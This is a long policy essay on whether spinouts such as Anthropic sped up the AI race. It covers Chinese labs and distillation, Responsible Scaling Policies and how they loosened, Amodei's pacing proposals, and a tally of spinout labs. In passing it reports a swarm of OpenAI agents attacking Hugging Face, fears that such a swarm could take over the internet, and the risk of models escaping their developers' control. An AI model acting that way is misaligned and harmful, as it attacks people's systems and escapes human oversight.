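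Then in July the Beijing start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps). Moonshot's own figures were less flattering than that headline. On the 35 benchmarks it published, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

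Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones depend heavily on which tests are used. China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, put the gap in October at around 3%, the lowest on record, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). But if scores are already close to the maximum, a 3% gap could represent many months of work. Most of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. The private results are probably more accurate, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

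The gap may also be widening again. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned in late November that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind because of chip export limits and an American crackdown on distillation.

### Followers or rivals?

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If Chinese labs stay close to the frontier mainly by distilling American models, they are not independent competitors, and so do not support the view that the competitors would have emerged anyway.

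Imagine a lab that does nothing but copy and is always six months behind the leader. If the leader pauses for four months, the copier soon runs out of new things to copy and has to pause too. A lab that does its own research carries on, and after those four months it is only two months behind. So a leader has much less reason to fear a pure copier, and much more freedom to slow down. (It may still lose customers to a cheaper copy, of course.)

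American AI companies have accused DeepSeek of distilling their models. They compete with DeepSeek, so they have an interest in making the accusation. Even if it is true, it doesn't show how much of DeepSeek's progress came from distillation.

Uneven results might help settle the question. When British and American government testers tried Kimi K3 on offensive hacking, it did much worse than the leading American models, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. A model trained on another's answers would be weak wherever the original refuses to answer. But a company that had put most of its effort into coding for paying customers might get the same pattern without copying. CAISI also notes that its estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

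Chinese labs seem to be more than copiers, since Inspur trained Yuan 1.0 at GPT-3's scale in 2021, when there was much less worth distilling. Without American frontier models to distill, they would probably still exist but be further behind. They don't depend on Anthropic in particular, because they could distill OpenAI's or Google's models instead. They would therefore have emerged without Anthropic's split from OpenAI, but because they are seven or eight months behind, they put less pressure on OpenAI than a rival that is level with it.

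### Three worlds without the split

What Anthropic's founders and investors would have done instead also affects whether another company would have taken its place. The most likely alternatives would have had quite different effects.

| Without the split | Number of contenders | Pace | Care |
|---|---|---|---|
| The founders stay, and OpenAI is stronger | One fewer. Google still enters in earnest after ChatGPT | Faster at OpenAI at first. Less outside pressure later | More safety researchers inside OpenAI, but under managers they distrust |
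| The founders scatter to Google and elsewhere | One fewer, though Google may catch up sooner | Slower at OpenAI, faster at Google | Google was slow to release models. The safety group loses its shared budget and purpose |
| Another team takes the funding | Possibly the same, but later | Slower until the new lab catches up, then similar | Probably less than at Anthropic, unless the investors insist on it |

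If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, the people who built GPT-3 would have kept working together with Microsoft's funding, and GPT-4 could easily have arrived sooner. OpenAI would also have had a longer lead, which its managers could have used for more testing. But a united and contented OpenAI is the least realistic of the three scenarios, because Amodei and Altman barely trusted each other by then.

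It is easier to imagine the group scattering to other labs. Amodei and Olah had both worked at Google before, and DeepMind was expanding its work on language models. They would have added less skill to DeepMind than OpenAI lost, since DeepMind could already train a model like Gopher, but Google was unwilling to release one. Amodei had argued at OpenAI for scaling fast and releasing late, so he might have fitted in well, and the public race might have started later. People who scatter also lose the benefit of having worked together, although the effect on their output varies a lot.

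In the remaining scenario, some other group raises the money. In 2021 few teams outside OpenAI, Google and Meta had the experience to attract $124 million, and Tallinn wanted a lab that cared about safety, so he might have backed nobody. After ChatGPT, far more investors were interested, and few of them asked about safety first. The most likely replacement is therefore a company that started in earnest in 2023, with ordinary investors and commercial aims.

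These scenarios can also combine. The founders might have gone to Google in 2021, and another start-up might have taken Amazon's billions two years later. There could then still be as many contenders today, and the split would have mattered mainly between 2021 and 2024.

### Later, weaker or less careful

Critics of the inevitability view can accept that another competitor would have emerged and still argue that the spinouts made a difference. A replacement that arrived two years later would have left OpenAI with one fewer rival for those two years, and a weaker replacement would have mattered less even after it arrived. Both points are much weaker if Google would have caught up with OpenAI anyway.

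If a less careful lab had emerged in Anthropic's place, it would have put the same pressure on OpenAI and done less to make the technology safe. Anthropic's defenders can use this point, because it means the split improved the labs' average conduct even if it didn't change their number. The LessWrong question allows for this only if the actual lab is more careful, relative to its capabilities, than the one it displaced, which nobody can observe.

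### xAI, Inflection and the trouble with examples

The start-ups that did appear are not proof that competitors would have emerged anyway, because an earlier spinout may have prompted them. In an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant asked what would have stopped some alternative company from becoming competitive, given that it could hire people away from the top labs. Another answered that xAI and Inflection were such alternatives, but that arguably they only got going because Anthropic's split had brought the race to "fever pitch".

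The first participant thought the competitors would probably have started anyway once ChatGPT came out. The second wasn't sure they would have attracted so much investment so quickly without Anthropic, and added that it was all bad either way.

The questioner and the respondent were partly discussing different scenarios. The questioner imagined that Anthropic existed but turned down Amazon's investment. In that case the race would already be under way, and Amazon could fund another lab. The respondent imagined that Anthropic had never existed, which makes it much less obvious that anyone would be looking for a rival to OpenAI.

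The founding dates give a little support to each side. Inflection started in 2022, some months before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT's success can't explain its founding, though Inflection raised most of its money afterwards. xAI started in 2023. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and quarrelled with Altman, which seems reason enough for him to start xAI even if Anthropic had never existed.

But the objection is still a fair point about method. A company that exists because of the race can't show that the race would have happened without one of its main participants. DeepMind and Zhipu are better evidence, because they were training language models before Anthropic could have influenced anyone.

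### "Someone else would do it"

The most general complaint about the inevitability view is that people can use it to excuse almost anything. Altman appealed to inevitability in his 2015 email to Musk, and Coxon says people at Anthropic do too.

Suppose five teams can each build a dangerous technology. Each can truthfully say that if it holds back, the other four will go ahead, so its own decision changes nothing. But this reasoning doesn't apply to the five as a group, because if they all hold back, nobody builds the technology. As more people accept the reasoning, more teams go ahead, which makes it more accurate for each team. This is one reason many lab researchers also want the labs to reach an agreement.

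The complaint doesn't refute the view, since sometimes someone else would have done it. If a doctor turns down a job and an equally good doctor takes it, no patient goes untreated as a result. But the complaint does mean that the claim needs evidence in each case. The evidence is strong that Google would have built large language models anyway, and fairly strong that Chinese labs would have. There is hardly any evidence that a second start-up would have reached the very frontier by 2023 or 2024.

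The argument that competitors would have emerged anyway also limits how Anthropic can defend itself. If a replacement would have done everything Anthropic has done, the company deserves neither blame for speeding up the race nor credit for its safety work. To keep the credit and avoid the blame, its defenders have to argue that another company would have sped up the race just as much but taken less care over safety. That could be true, but it depends on how much Anthropic's care has changed what other labs do.

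## The view that a careful rival makes the race safer

To defend Anthropic's part in the race, its supporters have to show that competing with it made other companies more careful. Amodei explains how this is supposed to happen in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He published the essay on 30 November 2026, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, so he had an interest in defending the company. But he describes the mechanism in enough detail to compare it with what the other labs did.

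### How the race to the top is supposed to work

According to Amodei, Anthropic changes its rivals' behaviour roughly as follows:

1. Anthropic develops safety methods for its own models and publishes them, so that other companies can use them.
2. Its responsible practices attract talented people.
3. Those who join tell the companies they turned down which practice made the difference.
4. Those companies copy the practice so as not to lose more recruits.

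Anthropic also publishes analyses of the risks, which should help the public oversee the whole industry.

Amodei works on the third step himself. When people accept a job because of some practice, he asks them to tell the other companies why. Once a few have done this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

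This could well work, because so few people can train frontier models that losing even a handful hurts a lab. But Amodei names neither the practices nor the companies, and a company can be interested in a practice without committing resources to it. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that anyone who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is proud of. Rivals may then misjudge how much recruits care about it, though Mowshowitz thinks the effects are usually good.

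Amodei's claim that Anthropic's existence could lower the total risk from AI relies heavily on other labs imitating its caution. Suppose three labs each have a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careful fourth lab enters with a 2% chance. The total rises from roughly 12% to roughly 14%. To offset its own risk, the newcomer has to get each of the others to cut theirs by a sixth, or by more if its arrival also makes them hurry. But if a careless lab with a 4% chance would otherwise have been the fourth, the careful one lowers the total from roughly 16% to roughly 14% even if no other lab imitates it.

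Amodei thinks the mechanism works better when Anthropic is in the lead, but he concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that the mechanism still works for a company that is not leading, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz emphasizes this point, arguing that a lab in second place could get much of the benefit, whereas a leader makes its rivals race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He also considers what Anthropic counts as the top "woefully inadequate".

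### Which labs copied the safety policy

The best-documented case of imitation is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2023) put into effect on 19 September 2023. It sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories handling dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its existing models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Each higher level required stronger safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could build a model before it had the safeguards that model required. Anthropic said in its announcement that it hoped the approach would start a race to the top if other frontier labs adopted it.

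OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, a similar document, in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic (2026), reviewing its own policy's record, counted both as following "within a few months", a description that fits OpenAI's three months better than Google DeepMind's eight.

Anthropic was not the only possible influence on them, however. It credited the general idea to Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and also mentioned policy proposals in Britain, the EU and the United States. *Anthropic's Responsible Capability Scaling* welcomed the British government's advocacy of such policies. Britain held the first international summit on AI safety that November, after Anthropic published its policy and before OpenAI published its own.

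Governments seem to have mattered even more for the labs that published their policies later. Google DeepMind published its framework a few days before a second summit, in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to write policies of this kind and publish them before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its policy that same month, probably in response to the deadline.

Still, Anthropic's example may have made it easier for governments to ask labs for such policies. Officials could point to a working policy at a company that was selling models, so no lab could easily call the idea impractical. Anthropic probably brought these policies forward by some months and influenced their content. It is much less clear that the other labs would have had no policies without Anthropic, since ARC Evals could have taken its idea to another company.

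Anthropic also reports that some companies have copied its classifiers, programs that screen users' questions and a model's answers to block help with biological weapons. This would be better evidence than the policies, because running the filters costs money and annoys some legitimate users, whereas almost any company can publish a document. But Anthropic doesn't name the companies. It also suggests that the principles behind these voluntary policies informed California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice, which require developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A law would keep the practice going even if the labs lost interest, though each lab still decides most of what goes into its policy.

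### How the promises loosened

Copying a promise makes the world safer only if the companies keep it when doing so hurts their business. In a footnote to the 2023 policy, Anthropic ruled out using other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for a dangerous model of its own, since that could lead to a "race to the bottom".

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework and allowed itself something close to that excuse. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly admit the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause.

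The reasoning behind this view works, but only for misuse. If a terrorist can already get help with a weapon from one company's unguarded model, a second unguarded model adds relatively little danger. But each model that might escape its developers' control is a separate danger, however many others there are and however careless their developers.

Anthropic first loosened its policy in smaller steps. In 2023 it promised to define the tests for level 4 before it first trained a level 3 model. It dropped that promise in March 2025, and in May it began applying level 3 safeguards. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also records that in May 2025 the company stopped requiring level 3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders, on the grounds that few employees could steal a model. The main promise remained at that stage. In the March 2025 version, Anthropic promised to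 withdraw a model from use, or even delete it, if it could not implement the required safeguards or an adequate substitute.

The big change came on 24 February 2026, when the third full version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen.

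What it now promises for highly capable models depends on where its rivals stand.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | It will delay until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor at this level has strong safeguards | It will delay until its own are at least as good |
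| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | It will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay |
| A competitor is level and careless | No promise to delay |

The last row follows from the other three. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might pause in cases the promises don't cover, and it called that month's changes mostly clarifications. In the July version, it says it "would strongly consider" pausing in those cases.

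Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments, but he preferred that it break them openly now rather than silently later. Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if others did not adopt similar commitments.

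Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, it had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for instance, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, the higher levels might require safeguards that no company could provide alone, such as security that could stop the most capable state hackers.

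These difficulties are real, and the first would exist without any competition. But together they suggest a limit to the race to the top, which seems to have spread the less demanding precautions. Anthropic says it could introduce the level 3 safeguards by itself "at reasonable costs", and it reports that others copied them. The more demanding safeguards might have required a long pause. No rival committed to them firmly enough to reassure Anthropic, and Anthropic gave up its own commitment.

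The new promises could still do some good, because labs might all slow down together if each agreed to be as careful as the others and could check what the others were doing. If they can't check, each has to guess, and a lab that guesses its rivals are careless has no obligation to wait.

### From holding back to leading

Anthropic's early supporters also had reason to expect little acceleration because the company seemed unwilling to push the frontier. It had held back the first Claude in 2022, and its March 2023 statement about not speeding up the field gave the same impression. But in that statement Anthropic mainly discussed what research it would publish, and did not promise to keep its products behind OpenAI's.

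In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 and said that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most of the usual benchmarks. Some people who worried about AI risk felt misled, because they had understood from conversations with the company's leaders that its releases would not meaningfully advance the frontier. Others replied that a remark about present intentions is not a commitment, and that matching or slightly beating a model OpenAI had finished long before hardly advanced the frontier. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't settle the argument in the critics' favour, because it makes a pause depend on safeguards and has no rule about staying behind competitors.

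A dispute about private conversations is hard to judge, but supporters had some reason to be surprised. A company that says it doesn't want to speed up the field, and lets investors and recruits believe it will stay a step behind, gains their trust whether or not it put that promise in writing. Some people may have joined or funded it because of that belief.

By 2026 Anthropic was clearly not holding back. Karpf (2026) wrote in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that it was winning the race, with two profitable quarters in a row and a public share sale on the way. Amodei would reply that a leader has more influence in raising other labs' standards. But the clearest early success of the race to the top, OpenAI's adoption of a similar safety policy in 2023, came when Anthropic was smaller than OpenAI and its models were behind. If a lab in second place could achieve that, leading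 would have to add a lot of influence to justify the extra speed.

### The call for pacing

In September 2026 Amodei began arguing for pacing, a deliberate slowdown like the one Coxon had just called for, but without a halt to development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones, which he said had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet.

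He still thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense. The models of that time could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own, and he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now that the models were worth studying, he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable argument about research, but it also justifies Anthropic's conduct while it was catching up.

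The September plan had three steps: outside evaluators inside each lab, agreed limits on speed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The evaluators would have roughly the same access as an employee and would check whether a company was keeping its safety promises, including during training.

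OpenAI's response is the best evidence so far for the race to the top. Reece (2026), in *Pacing the frontier*, quotes Altman calling the evaluators "a great idea" and saying "we will do the same". He responded within days, his promise concerned a specific practice, and no summit was approaching. But Anthropic's example may not explain the promise, since Altman also said that OpenAI had been discussing pacing for weeks, and the Hugging Face attack had given the company good reason to show concern. Promising to take evaluators is also easier than giving them real access. By November Anthropic had started working with its evaluators, and the White House had recommended similar steps to the whole industry.

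In the November essay, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had also delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use that model for research to improve later ones. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Dozens of technical staff had already moved from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others, including several of the most senior people in capabilities, were following.

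The new policy did not clearly require any of this. A clear lead would have triggered the promise to delay, but Amodei says American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic therefore did more than it had promised, which is evidence against the suspicion that it loosened the policy so it could stop caring about safety. Moving senior people is especially persuasive because it takes them off other work and directly raises the share of effort that goes into safety.

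Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model to estimate that the six-week delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race. Both statements can be true, because customers notice a late product even when the underlying research has barely slowed.

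Lifland rates the 14-day wait more highly. He estimates that if Anthropic kept it up the whole time AI was taking over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would gain about two months.

BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) treats the difference between 14 days and 60 as a sign of investor pressure to keep up. That explanation doesn't fit very well with Anthropic's share price, which rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently did not panic at a modest delay. Fear of falling behind other labs seems a better explanation for the short wait. The day before Amodei's essay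 appeared, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

Readers of the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* disagreed about whether the delay was real. One wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another answered that someone inside Anthropic would expose a fake delay. The embedded evaluators could settle such questions if they have the access Amodei describes and are free to publish what they find.

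A third reader defended Anthropic's unwillingness to stop unilaterally. Suppose there is an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic builds very powerful AI quickly, and a 60% chance if anyone else does. Then Anthropic would be making a mistake by dropping out, even though it would be better for everyone to slow down. The weakness is that Altman, or anyone else running a lab, can make the same argument by assigning the 80% to his own company.

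### Karpf's objection

Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but objects to letting the companies set their own limits. He thinks that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that Anthropic will revise them whenever they get in its way. He points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. The history of the Responsible Scaling Policy partly supports Karpf's prediction, although he was writing before Anthropic announced its delay.

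Karpf is especially doubtful about the evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors have power only because the state requires banks to admit them and can punish banks that misbehave. An evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the engineers at the next desk will eventually apply to join them. If Anthropic's backers pay the evaluators as much as the engineers, the evaluators are not very independent. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books.

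The small size of the field adds to the problem. METR, which Amodei suggests as an evaluator, was formerly ARC Evals and advised Anthropic on its original policy under that name. Even if METR is honest, it may find it awkward to condemn a company it has worked with for years.

The best reply is that Amodei wants the companies regulated. Even in September he called on governments to require the other labs to accept evaluators. In a passage of the November essay that Lifland quotes, he says the government should be able to block a model's release, and its training or use inside a company, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. He also wants mandatory testing by agencies or by organisations they license. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him as saying that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so states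 could go further. Complying with the federal law would not protect a company from being sued.

This answers much of the objection, because a company that only wanted convenient rules would be unlikely to ask for the government to have the power to stop its next model. Some of Karpf's worry remains. Rules based on what Anthropic already does would burden Anthropic less than its rivals, and Anthropic risks little by asking for a law before Congress is ready to pass one. But a rule can be good even if it helps the company that proposed it. Lifland thinks Amodei's plan would slow AI development far too little and that real safety probably requires an agreement with China, but still supports giving the government this power because the alternative is to trust each company to weigh the dangers of its own work.

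The reply makes Anthropic's role smaller than the original theory suggested. If the important safeguards need a law, pressure from recruits and customers is not enough to make rivals adopt them. A careful lab then contributes mainly by arguing for the safeguards in public, which outsiders can also do, and by showing legislators that a company can follow them without ruining its business. The value of that contribution depends on whether Congress acts, and by late 2026 it had not passed such a law.

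## How many spinouts became frontier competitors

Since 2021, people from OpenAI, Google and Meta have founded at least a dozen AI companies, including Anthropic, with hundreds of millions of dollars or more in funding. Departures have multiplied the competitors at the frontier if most of these companies became contenders, but have mainly moved talent around if most never caught up and lost their staff to the big labs again.

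### What counts as a contender

Whether a lab is a contender depends on how its rivals make their decisions, which outsiders can't watch. A count therefore has to rely on signs they can see:

1. The company's best model scores near the top of an independent index.
2. It trains its own models from scratch, with about as much computing as the leading labs use.
3. Rivals visibly respond to it.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests other companies' models, publishes an index that suits the first test. The October 2026 version combines nine evaluations of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. The questions or answers for 60% of the index are private, so developers can't easily train for them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57, and the two companies held the top five places. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was next with 50.

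It isn't obvious how close to the top a lab must be to count as a frontier competitor, but it is more sensible to count labs that have repeatedly been near the top over the past year or so than to go by current scores alone. With a limit of ten points behind the leader, Google passed in October, but its Gemini 4 Argon would have failed in November, after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 65 according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. OpenAI and Anthropic presumably didn't stop worrying about Google that month.

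The second test excludes companies that build on another lab's model. Their products may be excellent, but they depend on that lab for most of what those products can do.

The third test is the closest to the definition but the hardest to apply, because companies seldom admit that a rival made them change their plans. *Big AI thins out the competition as startups quit the race* (Lazzaro, 2024) cites a Financial Times report that Sam Altman asked investors in 2024 not to back rivals like Anthropic and xAI. This shows that Altman saw them as competitors for money, but not that either company affected OpenAI's releases. Hiring away a start-up's researchers is even weaker evidence, since a lab may want the people without caring about their models.

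### The companies

The table covers Anthropic, the best-known later spinouts and the wave of 2025 and 2026. Private companies disclose their funding unevenly, so most sums are approximate or minimums. The last column uses the Artificial Analysis chart that compares Fable 5.2 with selected models from 16 makers.

| Company | Founders came from | Money raised | Models, or aim | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
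| Anthropic | OpenAI | $141 billion | Claude | First on the index |
| xAI | Musk co-founded OpenAI. Most of his first researchers came from Google and DeepMind | More than $30 billion | Grok | Part of SpaceX, as SpaceXAI. On the chart |
| Mistral | Google DeepMind and Meta | About €2.8 billion by late 2025 | Many models, a lot of them open-weight | On the chart |
| Inflection | DeepMind | About $1.5 billion | Inflection-1, 2 and 2.5 | Left the frontier in 2024 |
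| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | OpenAI | About $3 billion | None by January 2026 | Not on the chart |
| Thinking Machines Lab | OpenAI | $2 billion, with a larger round in preparation | Inkling | On the chart |
| Reflection AI | Google DeepMind | More than $2 billion | Open-weight general-purpose models | On the chart |
| AMI Labs | Meta | About $1 billion | Models of the physical world | Not on the chart |
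| Ineffable Intelligence | Google DeepMind | About $1 billion | Systems that learn by trial and error | Not on the chart |
| Periodic Labs | OpenAI and Google DeepMind | $300 million at launch | AI for materials science | Not on the chart |
| Recursive Superintelligence | Several labs, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Reportedly at least $500 million | AI that improves itself | Not on the chart |
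| Mirendil | Anthropic | Reportedly sought $175 million | AI for scientific research | Not on the chart |
| Discovery Loop | Google | $1.2 billion | AI for machine learning, science and engineering | Not on the chart |

The size of SSI's April 2025 funding round is especially uncertain. PYMNTS's *Former OpenAI Employees Launch Their Own Startups* puts it at $6 billion, while other reports put it at $2 billion.

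Here is how the companies do on the three tests:

| Company | Scores near the best | Trains at frontier scale | Rivals respond | Contender? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | On and off | Yes | To some extent | On and off |
| Mistral | No | Trains its own, on a smaller scale | Little sign of it | No |
| Inflection | Nearly, by its own account, in March 2024 | Was getting there | Microsoft hired its team | Not any more |
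| Thinking Machines Lab | No | Trains its own, on a smaller scale | They hire its staff | No |
| Reflection AI | No | This is its aim | Little sign of it | No |
| SSI | No model to score | Unknown | Meta tried to buy it | No |
| The other six | No model to score | No sign of it | Little sign of it | Not so far |

Thinking Machines Lab trained a large model of its own but still did not become a frontier competitor. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded the company in February 2025, and about 20 former OpenAI employees joined her, according to the business news site Verdict. In July 2026 the company released its first model, which it had trained from scratch. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) reports that the model has 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active at any one time, and was trained on 45 trillion tokens (fragments of text, images, audio and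 video).

From these numbers we can estimate the computing involved. As a rule of thumb, training takes six calculations for each active parameter and each token:

6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵

That is about 35 times what OpenAI used for GPT-3, but only around half of the usual outside estimate for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. The estimate leaves out the later stages of training, which can be substantial. Even so, Inkling looks similar in scale to the frontier models of three years earlier.

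Inkling also did not score near the best. The company itself wrote that it was "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". Inkling has downloadable weights, and the leading models of that kind scored 32 on the index in October, so it was at least 26 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. 董's *前OpenAI CTO的首款AI大模型* cites a Financial Times report that Inkling's design drew on DeepSeek-V3 and its later training used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, both Chinese models.

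Mistral and Inflection both briefly came closer, by their own comparisons. In February 2024 Mistral ranked its largest model second only to GPT-4 among models available through an API. The next month Inflection said its newest model was approaching GPT-4. Neither company stayed that close. Inflection had little chance to, because Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff twelve days after that announcement.

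### Why xAI is a doubtful case

xAI has the best claim after Anthropic's to be a spinout that became a contender, but both halves of the claim are shaky. In August 2026 its model Grok 4.6 scored 61 on an older version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). That was level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and two points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5. It was also 23 points more than Grok 4.3 had managed, so xAI had been well off the pace not long before. By October it had no model in the top six.

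xAI is also a questionable example of a spinout. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, five years before he founded xAI, and had never been an OpenAI researcher. He did not take a team with him, and the researchers he hired in 2023 came from several companies, mostly Google and DeepMind. PYMNTS nevertheless lists xAI beside Anthropic in an article about companies that former OpenAI employees started.

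xAI could loosely be called a spinout because its founders had left existing labs. But its relevance to whether spinouts intensified the race depends on whether it would exist if nobody had split off from another lab. Musk had the money to start a lab and could have hired the same researchers even if he had never been involved with OpenAI. xAI seems more like a wealthy new entrant that recruited widely than a group of colleagues who left a lab together.

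### Why most of them fell short

The most obvious reason is the price of computing power. In November 2025, Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* put the cost of training a frontier-sized model at hundreds of millions of dollars and predicted it would soon approach $1 billion. Character.AI, a chatbot company that had raised $150 million, gave up building large models in 2024. Its interim chief executive said training them was "difficult to finance on even a very large start-up budget", Lazzaro reports.

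Even a start-up with enough money cannot always get the chips it needs. In *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, Kahn and Goldman (2026) point out that the established labs buy so many chips that Nvidia gives them priority, while Google has its own. But the new labs have an advantage, because they have few or no customers to serve and can use nearly all their chips for research.

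Chips may now be getting easier to find. In December 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*, a news aggregator, relayed a report that chip rental prices were falling. The head of the start-up Luma AI called this a "welcome correction" for new labs. But established labs can also rent the cheaper chips, so lower prices alone won't close the gap.

Many spinouts never tried to catch up with OpenAI. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, founded AMI Labs to work on world models, which simulate physical surroundings, because he thinks language models are the wrong approach. Periodic Labs works on materials. Sutskever has said SSI might release nothing until it has made a fundamental advance in keeping powerful AI under control. It would be unfair to call these companies failed contenders, and their founders would probably say the index measures the wrong thing.

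A narrow aim can still matter to the race, and Discovery Loop is the clearest example. Jeff Dean started it in August 2026 with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals, who were other senior people from Google (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*). Le and Vinyals are among the best-known researchers in the field, and Ghemawat built much of Google's computing infrastructure with Dean.

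Dean (2026), in *Our Seed Round*, writes that Discovery Loop has 43 people and has run more than 5,000 automated "improvement loops", in which AI agents try to improve its models and infrastructure. He also says its staff are at least ten times as productive as people elsewhere. This is a founder's claim about his own three-month-old company, based on measures he doesn't describe. But if Discovery Loop found a way to automate AI research and sold it to the big labs, it would speed up all of them without becoming a frontier competitor itself.

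The old labs don't always treat such departures as hostile. Alphabet, Google's parent company, invested in Discovery Loop, and owning part of the spinout gives it less reason to fear it. Meta said it would work with LeCun's company. Both relationships are much friendlier than Anthropic's with OpenAI.

### People who went back

Spinouts also have trouble keeping the people who made them attractive to investors. In January 2026 Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, all members of Thinking Machines Lab's founding team, returned to OpenAI within days of each other. At least two more researchers were leaving that week, one also for OpenAI. Another co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, had already gone to Meta. By November a third of the team had left, some for Meta, according to Стаценко in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*.

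Kahn and Goldman think money was probably a large part of it. A new lab can offer shares that might be worth a fortune, but the large companies can pay in cash or shares that employees can sell within months. A former OpenAI researcher who knew people at Thinking Machines told them that some were leaving for "insane packages" and others had been frustrated because they didn't know what product the company was building.

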